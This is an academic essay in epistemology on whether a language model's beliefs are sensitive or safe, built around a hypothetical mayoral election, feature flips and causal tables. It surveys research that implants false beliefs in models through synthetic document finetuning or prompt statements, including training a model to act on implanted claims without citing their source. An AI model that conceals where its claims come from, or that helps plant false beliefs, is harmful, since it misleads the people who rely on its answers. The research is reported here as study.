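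Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. If the boulder had not rolled, he would not have ducked, and if he had not ducked, he would not have survived. But it doesn't follow that if the boulder had not rolled, he would not have survived. When we imagine him not ducking, we assume the boulder is still rolling towards him. If it had never rolled, he would have had no need to duck.

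*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) quotes a related oddity that Lewis noticed. If Otto had come to the party, it would have been lively, but if both Otto and Anna had come, it would have been dreary. Both statements can be true, because the closest situation where Otto comes is one where Anna stays at home. If both had come, Otto would trivially have come. If counterfactuals chained, this and the first statement would imply that the party would have been lively with both of them there.

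The same thing can happen with the election. Suppose that if Ruiz had lost, she would have alleged fraud, and for months every article about the election would have been about her. Training would not have given the model a feature encoding her victory, because the articles would have reported her defeat. But it would have linked her name to the election so strongly that the model would have answered "Ruiz" when asked who won. In the actual world there was no scandal and the link is weak, so the model names her opponent when the researcher flips R. The argument's conclusion is therefore false in this case, even though both of its premises are true.

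We can repair the inference by keeping the supposition that Ruiz lost when we move to the second conditional. Let F stand for her victory, D for the reports' naming her as the winner and A for the model's doing so, and let ∧ mean "and". The following inference is valid:

- ¬F ⇒ ¬D: if Ruiz had lost, the reports would not have named her.
- (¬F ∧ ¬D) ⇒ ¬A: if Ruiz had lost and the reports had not named her, the model would not have named her.
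- Therefore ¬F ⇒ ¬A: if Ruiz had lost, the model would not have named her.

To see why, take the closest situation where Ruiz lost. The reports don't name her there. This is also the closest situation where she lost and the reports don't name her, because any closer one would also be a closer situation where she lost. So the model doesn't name her there either. Mueller lists conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern under which dependence carries over from one step to the next, and two of them have the same form as the premises of this rule. The hiker's case doesn't satisfy the rule, because if the boulder had not rolled and he had not ducked, he would have been fine.

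The rule works equally well with R in place of D. We then need to know that if Ruiz had lost, R would have been different, and that if she had lost and R had been different, the model would not have named her. A successful flip doesn't quite establish the second claim, because it changes R in a situation where Ruiz still won and the model still learned from reports of her victory. In the fraud example, the flip succeeds, but the model would still have named Ruiz if she had lost and R had been different.

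The flip overrides whatever influence the reports normally have on R, so it provides no evidence that R would have been different if Ruiz had lost. Evidence from a flip would be more useful if R were a bottleneck, meaning that the vote could affect the answer only through R. Mueller doubts that single neurons, attention heads or learned features often meet this condition, because the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers between two points. He thinks a layer's whole output may be a bottleneck, since everything the later layers receive passes through it. But even that is not enough for a fact learned in training, because the reports of Ruiz's victory adjusted the weights in every layer, including those after R. If she had lost, those later layers would also have been slightly different and might have treated the same activity differently.

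### A flip that works on an insensitive belief

We can use a small causal model to state exactly how a successful flip differs from a sensitive belief. Each variable is 1 or 0. F is 1 if Ruiz won, D is 1 if the reports say she won, R is 1 if the feature encodes that she won, and A is 1 if the language model names her. A flip sets R to 0 and leaves the other equations alone. We stipulate this in the causal model, but we have to show that it holds in a real network. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* warns that using Pearl's "do" notation both for operations on equations and for actions in the world can obscure such questions.

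Suppose a hasty editor doesn't wait for the count but simply names the candidate who comes first on the ballot paper, who happens to be Ruiz. The equations are then:

**D = 1, R = D, A = R**

| Situation | F (vote) | D (reports) | R (feature) | A (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The researcher flips R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruiz loses the election | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

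The flip succeeds in changing the answer from 1 to 0. But if Ruiz had lost, the model would have had the same feature and given the same answer, so its belief is insensitive. Her victory didn't cause the belief either, because F does not appear in any of the equations. Assuming the order of names on the ballot didn't influence voters, the victory and the belief also have no common cause of the kind Goldman allows.

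Suppose an honest editor who waits for the count replaces the hasty one, so that D = F. Ruiz wins, and the honest editor prints the same article, word for word. The training data are therefore the same, and if the developers also make the same random choices during training, they get an identical model. Every possible flip gives the same result as before. But the model's belief is now sensitive, because the honest editor would have reported a defeat if Ruiz had lost.

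A more precise flip would not help, nor would any other experiment confined to the model, because the two cases differ only in what happened at the newspaper. The researcher has to find out how the editor works. The model might contain some information about that, for instance if its training data included complaints about the newspaper's habits. But she would be using the model as a source about the newspaper, and would still have to judge what the newspaper would have printed if Ruiz had lost.

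### A flip that fails on a sensitive belief

In another causal model, the editor is honest and the language model encodes the result in two places, either of which is enough to produce the answer:

**D = F, R₁ = D, R₂ = D, A = max(R₁, R₂)**

Here "max" means the larger of the two values, so A is 1 if at least one of the copies is 1.

| Situation | F (vote) | D (reports) | R₁ | R₂ | A (answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
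| What actually happens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The researcher flips R₁ only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The researcher flips R₂ only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The researcher flips both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ruiz loses the election | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher knows about only one copy and flips it, the model will still name Ruiz, and the researcher may conclude that the feature plays no part in the answer. But the belief is sensitive and causally connected to the vote. If Ruiz had lost, the reports would have been different, and so would both copies and the answer.

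Philosophers call this overdetermination, which differs from preemption in that both copies are active at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses an equation of the same form for two children who throw rocks at a window at the same moment. It presents one analysis, based on a proposal of Halpern's, in which each throw still counts as a cause because it belongs to a smallest set of events that would all have to change for the window to stay intact. By the same reasoning, each copy is a cause of the model's answer, even though flipping either copy alone has no effect.

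It is not clear how often this happens in real language models. In 2024, Mueller wrote that redundancy was common in neural networks but that nobody had yet found true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several parts of a network contribute to the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing one still makes a measurable difference. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues report finding "OR gates", where any one of several inputs is enough to activate the next component. They say that these gates typically link backup paths for the same function. Some of these may be cases of preemption.

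Chen and colleagues also explain how to detect such gates. Ordinary activation patching is one form of what they call a noising intervention. In a denoising intervention, the researcher instead runs the model on the second prompt and restores part of its activity from the original one. In the causal model with two copies, she would start with R₁ and R₂ both at 0 and set R₁ to 1. The answer would change from 0 to 1, showing that R₁ alone can produce a 1. If the answer required both copies, as in an AND gate, denoising one copy would leave the answer at 0, but noising one would change it from 1 to 0. Using both interventions can therefore distinguish an answer that needs only one copy from an answer that needs both.

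A defender of the flip could say that the researcher changed only half of the belief, and that flipping all of it would have worked. This is a fair reply for the example, where the table shows that flipping both copies changes the answer. In practice, the researcher doesn't know how many copies there are or where to find them. Just 20 candidate components give more than a million combinations to try, and Mueller concludes that testing all combinations in a real model is not feasible. Finding every copy also would not help with the hasty editor, whose model had only one copy and changed its answer as soon as that copy was flipped.

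### What we count as the belief

These results might seem to depend on treating R as the model's belief. Some people would instead identify a belief with a disposition to answer, so the model believes Ruiz won if it would name her when asked normally.

In the case of the hasty editor, the belief is insensitive on either view. If Ruiz had lost, R would still have encoded her victory and the model would still have been disposed to name her. In the case of the honest editor and the two copies, the belief is sensitive on either view, because both the copies and the disposition would have been different if she had lost.

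The flip shows different things on the two views. If the belief is R, the researcher reverses the belief directly, and the changed answer shows the belief's effect rather than what the belief depends on. If the belief is the disposition to answer, she has shown that it depends on R, but not that R depends on the vote. In the fraud example, the choice of view also determines whether the belief is sensitive. If Ruiz had lost, the model would have lacked a feature encoding her victory but would have named her anyway. The belief is therefore sensitive if it is R and insensitive if it is the disposition.

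### Facts that could not have been otherwise

The argument from flips has a different problem with facts that could hardly have been otherwise. Barrington is as confident as he could be that Socrates was not thinking about the new PlayStation when he took the hemlock. But his belief is insensitive, because he would still hold it in the absurdly distant situations where Socrates was thinking about it. A language model's belief about this would presumably be insensitive too, for reasons unrelated to how the model works. Yet a researcher could in principle flip the feature for this fact, just as she could for the fact about the mayor.

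Arithmetical truths such as 7 + 5 = 12 hold in every possible situation, so there is no situation in which to check what a model would believe if they were false. On the standard account, a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part is automatically true, so a model's belief that 7 + 5 = 12 is sensitive however the model came by it, as with the guess that 1,009 is prime. (Safety has a similar difficulty with necessary truths.) A researcher could still try to change the model's answer by replacing its activity for "12" with its activity for "11". The belief would be sensitive whether or not the answer changed, so the experiment doesn't measure sensitivity.

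The obvious response is to reject the standard account of such counterfactuals. Topey (2020) defends this response in *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility*, as part of a debate about mathematical knowledge. Platonists hold that mathematical facts concern abstract objects that exist independently of us and have no effect on anything physical. If so, it is hard to see why our mathematical beliefs would match the facts, except by luck. Hartry Field expressed this worry in terms of sensitivity, because it seems that we would have had the same mathematical beliefs even if the facts had been different. Critics reply that the facts could not have been different, so our beliefs are trivially sensitive and the worry is unfounded.

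In *Saving Sensitivity*, Topey thinks the critics are considering the wrong set of situations. When someone asks whether their own belief is true only by luck, they are asking whether they picked out their actual situation by accident from those they can't definitively rule out by reasoning alone. Some of these situations may in fact be impossible. Topey calls a belief that passes the sensitivity test over these situations "first-personally sensitive".

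People seem to reason sensibly about impossible situations. Topey cites David Liggins's example of Pierre, a mathematician who spends his life trying to prove a conjecture and is disappointed when someone proves it false. We would naturally say that Pierre would have been happy if he had proved the conjecture, even though that was impossible. The standard account also allows us to say that he would have been miserable if he had proved it, which would be a strange thing to say.

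Topey's proposal is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether a model has a first-person perspective, or what it can rule out by reasoning alone. For a sum as easy as 7 + 5, anyone who can count may be able to rule out every alternative, which would make the belief trivially sensitive again. A model's guess that 1,009 is prime is a better candidate for the kind of belief he has in mind.

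Even if we set these doubts aside, Topey's proposal doesn't help the argument from flips. If platonists are right, the nearest situation where 7 + 5 is 11 is physically identical to the actual one, with the same textbooks, training data and weights. The model would therefore still answer "12", so its belief would be *insensitive*, whereas on the standard account it was trivially sensitive. Changing the account reverses the verdict but doesn't change what happens when a researcher flips the feature.

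Someone who rejects platonism could say that if 7 + 5 were 11, people who put seven apples with five would have noticed, and the textbooks would have been different. The model's belief might then be nontrivially sensitive. But its sensitivity would depend on what the textbooks would have contained, just as the sensitivity of the belief about Ruiz depends on what the newspaper would have printed.

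### What a successful flip does establish

A successful flip that isn't an artefact shows that the model uses the feature to produce its answer, which is one of the four criteria for belief. According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann objected that decoding alone was not enough, and Marks and Tegmark then intervened on the states they had found. Flips therefore help to establish Nozick's condition 2, that the subject believes p, rather than condition 3, the sensitivity condition.

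They also establish one link, from R to A, in the causal chain from the vote to the answer. Whether that link is part of the connection Goldman requires between fact and belief depends on what the belief is. If the belief is the disposition to answer, the link is the last part of that connection. If the belief is R, the connection ends at R, and the flip shows only what happens afterwards. On either view, the chain may be broken earlier, as it was with the hasty editor.

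Flips can also show that one belief rests on another, which matters for a different part of Topey's defence of sensitivity. He regards sensitivity as an imperfect stand-in for a more basic property, a belief's responsiveness to the part of the world it is about. For example, his belief that he doesn't falsely believe he has hands is insensitive. It would be false only if he believed he had hands but had none, and he would then still believe he wasn't mistaken. But he holds it on the same grounds as his belief that he has hands, and he has that second belief because he has hands. Topey concludes that the insensitive belief inherits its responsiveness from the sensitive one, and so is not true merely by accident.

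Suppose the model also believes, in the same way, that it is not mistaken about Ruiz's victory. If flipping R changes the model's answers to both "Who won?" and "Are you sure you're right about that?", that is some evidence that the second belief depends on R. The second belief would then respond to the vote as much as R does, which is a good deal with the honest editor and not at all with the hasty one.

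### Facts supplied in the prompt

The argument from flips is most convincing when the fact reaches the model through the prompt. Suppose the prompt lists the first twenty moves of a game of Othello, and the model has to say whether the disc on a certain square is black or white. Let p be the proposition that the disc is black after these moves. The moves settle whether p is true, so the researcher can change the fact by typing in different moves. She can then check each step separately:

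- She changes the moves so that the disc is white, and reads the feature R. If R now encodes "white", it responds to the fact.
- She looks at the answer in the same run. If the model now answers "white", the answer has changed along with the fact and the feature.
- She restores the original moves and flips R. If the answer changes, the model uses R.
- She changes the moves again but holds R at its original value. If the model goes back to answering "black", the moves affect this answer mainly through R.

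For the alternative moves that the researcher tried, the first two checks provide what the valid rule requires, so she can test something like premise 1 directly. In the election example, a probe could only compare Ruiz with candidates in other towns, but in the game she can create the alternative situation by running the same model on moves that make p false. The weights also stay the same whichever moves she enters, so the fact cannot also affect the answer through training.

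The Othello-GPT experiments, which both decoded the model's representation of the board and edited it, provide roughly this kind of evidence. They are probably the best evidence that work on features has found something like sensitivity in a model.

But even here, the researcher establishes sensitivity by changing the moves and seeing that the answer depends on the position, not by the flip. She could have done this without knowing anything about R. The flip adds an explanation of how the model gets from the moves to the answer. This is still useful because it can expose a model that gives the right answers by relying on something other than the position, and so might fail in a game she hasn't tried.

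She also has to choose which alternative moves to test. Many lists of moves would leave the disc white, some differing from the original in a single move and others having little in common with it. Sensitivity concerns the closest alternatives, so she should begin with the smallest changes that keep the game legal. She should also make sure that the model isn't recalling a famous game from its training data. According to Fierro and colleagues, Biran and colleagues discarded facts that a model could predict correctly even without critical parts of the input, on the grounds that it was only guessing. A similar precaution would help here.

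This works because p is about the position that follows from the listed moves. If the question is instead about a game two people played at a club last night, the moves in the prompt are only a record of it. A scorekeeper who wrote down the wrong move would mislead the model just as the hasty editor might have. Changing the moves in the prompt would show the researcher how the model responds to the scoresheet, but not whether the scoresheet would have been different if the players had moved differently.

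## Interventions that change the fact or its traces

A feature flip doesn't change the vote or the reports, so a test of sensitivity has to begin with a fact intervention, which changes either the fact itself or the traces through which the model learns of it. The model must then form its belief in its usual way from the resulting traces.

Researchers can approach this in four ways. In the table, F, D, R and A again stand for the fact, the reports, the feature and the answer.

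| What the researcher does | Links tested | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| States a different result in the prompt | From the prompt to A | The model learns from training data much as it reads a prompt, and the reports would have differed |
| Trains the finished model further on different reports | D → R → A | Learning something late resembles learning it the first time, and the reports would have differed |
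| Trains a new model on an altered corpus | D → R → A | The reports would have differed |
| Compares models from before and after a real change | F → D → R → A | Nothing else that changed matters, and an earlier time can stand in for a different outcome |

### A different result in the prompt

The easiest method is to write "Ana Ruiz lost the election" above the question. If the model then names her opponent, it has responded to a report of her defeat. But its original belief came from training, while this answer may come from the prompt alone.

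*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2025) studied how models choose between answering from the prompt and answering from what they learned in training. The researchers gave a model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", with an instruction either to rely on it or to ignore it. The model passed only if it answered "London" under the first instruction and "Paris" under the second. After fine-tuning on this task, versions of three open models (Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2) reached 85–95% accuracy. In each model, the researchers found a single direction in one layer that controlled the choice. Shifting the layer's activations one way along it made the model answer from the prompt, and shifting them the other way made it answer from its training. The same direction worked in versions of the models without the fine-tuning.

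A false statement in the prompt can therefore change the answer without changing what the model has stored. In Nozick's terms, the model then uses a different method, just as the grandmother in his example would have relied on her family's word instead of seeing her grandson if he had been ill.

Models often make the switch explicit. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false statements in a marked field at the top of the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and counted how often it acted on a statement without mentioning its source. On simple questions, the unmodified model did this only 9% of the time, and when it went along with a statement, it almost always cited the prompt. They then trained the model on documents about many false statements, with each document preceded by its statement in the same field. For statements the model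 had never seen, the rate rose to 65% after training on 100 statements and to 86% after 10,000.

The trained model still gave up these claims more easily under questioning than models trained on documents about one particular claim. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for not mentioning the field, which they acknowledge makes their measure harder to trust. Whether the model mentions its source hardly matters for a test of sensitivity, because it is still reading the claim from the prompt, which is not how it learned that Ruiz won.

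Models also don't always accept what the prompt states. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, asked GPT-4o 200 science questions with various kinds of evidence in the prompt. It answered 73% correctly without evidence, 91.5% with sound evidence, and 67.5% with evidence altered to conflict with the truth. The altered evidence therefore misled it on some questions but left most of its correct answers unchanged. When the evidence gave the right answer but based it on guesswork or vague memory, the model scored 88%, almost as high as with sound evidence. A model may therefore get a true answer from a lucky guess in its prompt, with no better grounds for it than the guesser had.

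Changing the prompt works as a test when the model normally gets the fact from the prompt, as in the Othello example. It also works for a chatbot that looks up election results on the web. The researcher can replace the page the search returns with one reporting that Ruiz's opponent won, and the chatbot will still use its ordinary method. The researcher still has to find out whether the real page would have been different if Ruiz had lost.

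### Further training on false reports

Synthetic document finetuning aims to change what a model has stored by training it on documents written for that purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to train Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, on 24 false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, they wrote a "universe context", a description of several paragraphs of a world where the claim is true. Another language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

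Some of the claims were plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would only repeat the claims or also rely on them elsewhere, such as by writing oven software that uses 450°F for cakes after learning that bakers usually bake them at that temperature.

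The model trained on the claims relied on most of them. It also generally kept them when a second model argued against it over four turns, and when the researchers told it that its recent training had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense. Models that had only received a claim in a prompt used it in many tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Directly editing the weights worked poorly throughout.

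The model's internal activity changed too. Probes for truth mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but failed to detect any about events after the model's training cut-off and three of the five about earlier events. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily indicate disbelief, since the synthetic documents also had peculiarities of style.

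These results are good evidence that a model's beliefs follow the documents it learns from. If the reports had named Ruiz's opponent as the winner, the model would probably have believed them. The results may not fully apply to Ruiz, though, because the implanted claims typically took hold only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and her victory may appear in just a few articles. Many of the claims also had to displace something the model already believed, whereas in a world where Ruiz lost, the model would never have learned that she won.

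The absurd claims were harder to implant. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This result shows a conflict between the new documents and the old ones. Although the new documents did not fully dislodge the model's original belief about gravity, that does not show the belief was insensitive, because the experiment did not test how the model would have responded to a world with different gravity. The researchers changed the training text about one law and left the rest of the model's knowledge of physics in place. If gravity really did weaken with the cube of distance, almost everything in the training data about orbits and tides would have been different too.

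### Training on an altered corpus

The researcher could avoid these problems by training a second model from scratch. She would replace the reports of Ruiz's victory with reports of Ruiz's defeat in a copy of the original corpus, then repeat the training with the same random choices. This would test the whole path from the reports to the answer, including any effect of the reports on the layers after R. Even if the new model named the opponent, she would still need separate evidence for the other premise of the valid chaining rule, that the reports would have differed if Ruiz had lost.

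She would first have to find the relevant documents. Methods for tracing answers to training data can help, and Fierro and colleagues mention them as one way to supply a justification for a model's belief. These methods typically estimate how an answer would change if a given document counted for slightly more or less in training. Sensitivity concerns what the model would believe if the newspaper had reported whatever it would have reported after a defeat. Removing the documents would not test this, because it would show what the model would believe without those reports.

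Training a large model twice to change one election result would be extremely expensive. The nearest experiment used small models and varied the corpus's end date rather than a single fact. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, produced one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, using only text available by that year. They gave each model a list of three successive American presidents, with the years they took office, and had it fill in the next name. The models named the right president in 67 of the 83 cases that fell within their cut-offs and in none that fell later.

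The clearest result concerns the 2000 election. The models for 1999 and 2000 wrongly filled in Bill Clinton as the president who took office in 2001, while every later model gave "George W." All the models had the same fine-tuning data, which the researchers had filtered to exclude anything after 1999. The difference must therefore have come from pretraining, when each model learned from text up to its own year.

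The results for the 2008 election show that reports in the corpus don't guarantee a belief. The models for 2010 to 2014 correctly named Barack Obama, but those for 2015 to 2024 reverted to "George W.", although their training text must have mentioned Obama's presidency very often. This looks more like a failure of adherence than of sensitivity. It could also be an effect of the prompt's wording, since the researchers tested only one.

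Consecutive models in this series differ by a whole year of text, so the series doesn't isolate the effect of an election result. But it suggests that a proper experiment is feasible at a small scale. The base models were trained on about 70 billion tokens, while a Qwen model of similar size was trained on 31 times as many. A researcher could train two models of this kind on corpora that differ only in who won an election and what followed from it. The results might not hold for a much larger model.

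### Before and after a real change

Sometimes a fact changes without the researcher intervening. When a new mayor takes office, newspapers report it and developers train new models on those reports. Comparing an older model with a newer one then covers the whole chain from the fact to the answer, including the newspapers' reporting.

The pattern appears in general tests of what models know. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' accuracy was fairly stable for notable world events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for those from 2023 to 2025, as the models' training data ran out. The models also refused more often to answer questions about the later period.

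Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, made a more controlled comparison. They collected 1,342 facts about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, with the exact dates on which each person or company took over. For each of six models, they trained a probe to detect from the model's internal activity whether a fact had changed since its training. They then gave pairs of models identical questions about facts that had changed between the two models' cut-offs. Across twelve such pairs, the probability that the model with the earlier cut-off had the higher probe score ranged from 0.975 to 0.998.

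The probe could not have detected the later change itself, because the earlier model had no information about it. The researchers think the probe detects how strongly possible officeholders compete when the model retrieves a name. In most pairs, the two models also came from different developers, so they differed in much more than their knowledge of one change. And the comparison used probe scores, which do not show whether the two models gave different answers.

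Comparing a model trained before the election with one trained afterwards could mislead, even if their answers were compared perfectly. Suppose the only report comes from the hasty editor. The earlier model doesn't believe that Ruiz won and the later one does, so the belief seems to depend on her winning. But the later model would have believed it even if she had lost, because the editor would have falsely reported that she won. The comparison misses this because the earlier model was trained before there were any reports of the result.

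The researcher can reduce this problem by comparing models across many changes, especially ones that journalists did not expect. An editor who relied on the ballot paper would get many elections wrong, and models trained on his reports would repeat the mistakes. This comparison gives evidence about how reliably reports follow results in general, but the researcher still needs to know how Ruiz's newspaper worked to judge her case.

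She also needs to know which events each model's training data could cover, and published cut-off dates are a poor guide. For a range of models, *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the developer's stated cut-off with the model's own answer and with test results. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer stated August 2023, the model answered 2021, and the tests indicated April and August 2023. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may have information about events up to a few months after its stated cut-off. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimated cut-offs from the verb tenses that models associate with different years. Its estimates for 13 models were off by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for an earlier method. An error of 0.85 years could still put an election on the wrong side of a model's cut-off.

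A simpler way to test beliefs about the present is to wait for the fact to change and ask the same model again. Elbadry and colleagues asked a Llama-2 model with a cut-off in September 2022 who governed Pennsylvania in 2024. It named Tom Wolf, the governor at the time of its training, although Josh Shapiro had since replaced him. If a model relies only on its training, its belief that Ruiz is mayor *now* cannot respond to her resigning last week. Its belief that she won the last election could still be sensitive, because the election was decided before the training.

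### What the newspaper would have printed

The experiments with implanted claims show that models can acquire false beliefs from false documents in much the same way as they acquire true beliefs from true ones. This is sensitivity to reports, but no experiment on the model can settle whether it amounts to sensitivity to the fact, as with the honest and the hasty editor. The researcher would have to find out how the newspaper has handled surprising results and whether anyone would have corrected a mistake in time. For other facts, she might have to ask how an encyclopedia checks its entries.

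The model's belief is second-hand, but so are the beliefs of most people in the town, who also learned from the newspaper that Ruiz won. If the editor didn't wait for the count, their beliefs are as insensitive as the model's, and examining their brains would not reveal it. Philosophers call what we learn from others testimony, and Fierro and colleagues quote J. L. Austin's view that relying on it is "an essential part of the act of communicating". If people can know who won by reading a newspaper that waits for the count, the model's dependence on the same newspaper is no reason to deny that it knows.

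A better objection is that people choose whom to believe. Someone who trusts only reporters who attended the count can form a sensitive belief in a town full of rumours. Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such selectiveness in the model they tested. They rewrote their synthetic documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, invented ones, or no particular source, and this made no clear difference to what the model believed. They also put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the absurd claims. Yet the model easily recognised that these documents were false when the researchers asked it directly whether they were trustworthy.

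A human reader who noticed such a warning would normally treat the document differently. Still, all the synthetic documents about a claim agreed, so the experiment doesn't show which sources a model believes when they conflict. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work in which models favoured the more frequent claim, and other work in which they favoured sources that looked trustworthy. In the case where Ruiz's supporters had hundreds of false posts ready, a model that goes by frequency would have believed the posts, while one that favours trustworthy sources might have believed the careful reporter.

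A researcher can investigate this part by training a model on a corpus that contains both the posts and the accurate article. This tests how the model responds to the reports that a defeat would have produced, but she has to study the town to learn what those reports would have been.

### Choosing the alternative corpus

The researcher then has to decide how much of the corpus to change. Ruiz's defeat would have affected the articles about the count and also later ones, such as those that call her Mayor Ruiz or describe her new head of planning. If the researcher leaves the later articles as they are, the model may still believe that Ruiz won because most of its training data implies it. Its belief would then look insensitive only because the corpus describes a world that could hardly exist. So the researcher should make the corpus reflect whatever would have followed from the defeat, including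 any scandal it would have caused.

Slocum and colleagues faced the same choice when they wrote their universe contexts. Before generating any documents, they had to settle questions such as whether a different law of gravity would change the length of the year or whether something else would keep it the same. When they revised a set of poor documents, making them more consistent with the universe context substantially strengthened the implanted belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

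Deciding what to change before the election is harder. If the final poll put Ruiz ahead, the researcher could leave it as it was, so that voters changed their minds at the last moment, or replace it with one that put the opponent ahead. The choice may make no difference for a model that learned the result from reports of the count. But it may matter for a second model whose training data ends the day before the election. That model infers from the final poll that Ruiz will win, and names her when someone later asks who won.

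| What the researcher changes | Model that learned from the count | Model that predicted from the poll |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the count only | Unclear, because later news still implies that Ruiz won | Names Ruiz: insensitive |
| Reports of the count and later news | Names the opponent: sensitive | Names Ruiz: insensitive |
| Reports of the count, later news and the poll | Names the opponent: sensitive | Names the opponent: sensitive |

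The second model's training data contains neither reports of the count nor later news, so the first two changes would leave both its training text and the resulting model the same. Changing the poll as well reverses the verdict, even though the model's actual belief and how it was formed are the same in every row.

Deciding whether to change the poll raises the question of backtracking in practice. If Ruiz won narrowly, the closest world in which she lost differs by only a few votes on election day, so the poll stays the same. The second model's belief is then insensitive, which fits the view that it predicted the result but never learned it. If Ruiz had been far ahead for months, a world where her support suddenly collapsed on election day is less obviously closer than one where she was never popular.

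Keeping the poll fixed also has the practical advantage of separating a model that learned the result from one that predicted it. If the researcher changes everything, including the poll, both models pass. But this doesn't show that a fixed poll gives the right counterfactual, and someone who thinks we can know things by induction may not want the predicting model to fail.

The researcher could instead train models on several alternative corpora and weight each by its probability given that Ruiz lost, as Roush's probability version suggests. If 80% of that probability is on defeats where Ruiz still led the final poll, the predicting model has only a 0.2 probability of avoiding the false belief. If the town's polls are so accurate that 95% is on defeats the poll would have predicted, the model's probability of avoiding it is 0.95, and it may pass. The researcher should therefore choose the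 corpora and their weights before training any models, and report the result for each corpus separately.

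## What safety requires, and which interventions would test it

Training a model on a corpus in which Ruiz lost shows what it would have believed if she had. Many philosophers now think that whether the model knows she won depends on something else, namely how easily its belief could have been false. This is the safety condition, which has largely replaced sensitivity in contemporary epistemology, according to *Beware of Safety*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the versions of its three main defenders:

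- **Ernest Sosa:** if S believed p, p would be true (Bp ⇒ p).
- **Timothy Williamson:** S could not easily have been wrong in a similar case.
- **Duncan Pritchard:** the belief is true in most nearby situations, and in all very close ones, where S forms it in the same way.

Bertrand Russell's stopped clock is an example of an unsafe belief. At noon, someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier and correctly believes that it is noon. Had she looked a few minutes sooner or later, she would have formed the same belief and been wrong.

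Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close situation, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones because he thinks luck comes in degrees. Someone is luckier if a sniper's bullet misses her by a centimetre than if it misses by a metre. We use a version close to Pritchard's: S's belief that p is safe if p is true in nearly all the close situations where S believes p on the same basis. Situations where S has no belief about p don't count against safety. A pedestrian who sees a car coming might easily have been looking at a squirrel and not noticed the car, but this doesn't make her belief about the car unsafe.

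The basis is what Nozick called the method, and the verdict again depends on how finely we describe it. In *Skeptical Success*, Cross retells a case of Goldman's in which you see a dachshund and believe there is a dog in front of you. If the dachshund had not been there, a hyena would have been, and you would have taken it for a dog. If your basis was "looking at an animal", you could easily have been wrong. But Williamson describes bases very finely, so he treats seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different bases. He would presumably say the same about the hyena, so your belief could still be safe.

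### Why safety is not sensitivity reversed

Sensitivity is ¬p ⇒ ¬Bp, and Sosa's version of safety is its contrapositive, Bp ⇒ p. The two aren't equivalent, because counterfactuals, unlike the conditionals of elementary logic, don't always have the same truth value as their contrapositives.

In Lewis's example, Boris wanted to go to a party but stayed away to avoid Olga, who went and would have been glad to see him. "If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone" is true. Its contrapositive, "If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone", is false, because he would have gone if she had stayed away.

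Sensitivity depends on the closest situation where p is false, however far away it is. Safety depends on all the close situations where S believes p on the same basis, and only on those. So one condition can hold while the other fails when p is false only in remote situations, and also when it is false in several close ones.

Suppose a model always answers "no" when asked whether an asteroid struck the town yesterday, and believes it. No asteroid struck or was anywhere near, so the belief is true in every close situation and therefore safe. But the belief is insensitive, because the model's training ended months ago and it would have believed the same if an asteroid had struck.

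Some insensitive beliefs seem to be knowledge, such as Ernie's belief that his bag of rubbish is in the basement. Safety allows him to know this, as long as the bag could not easily have got stuck. It also allows the zoo visitor to know that the zebra is not a painted mule, provided the zoo could not easily have put one there. This is one reason many philosophers prefer safety to sensitivity.

A belief can also be sensitive but unsafe, as in another of Goldman's examples. Mary has an unreliable thermometer that happens to show her temperature correctly as 38°C. In the closest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in other close situations, nobody distracts her and the thermometer misleads her.

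The same can happen to a language model. Suppose Ruiz won a local election by a handful of votes. One honest reporter published the result after the count, and 99 fabricated pages, all written beforehand, also announced that Ruiz had won. The developers kept only one page about each local election, chosen at random, and happened to keep the honest one. If a few people had voted differently and nothing else had changed, that page would have named Ruiz's opponent and the model would not have believed that Ruiz won. Its belief is therefore sensitive. But if the random choice had also been different, which is only one more small change, the model would have been given one of the 99 fabricated pages and would have falsely believed that Ruiz won, so its belief is unsafe.

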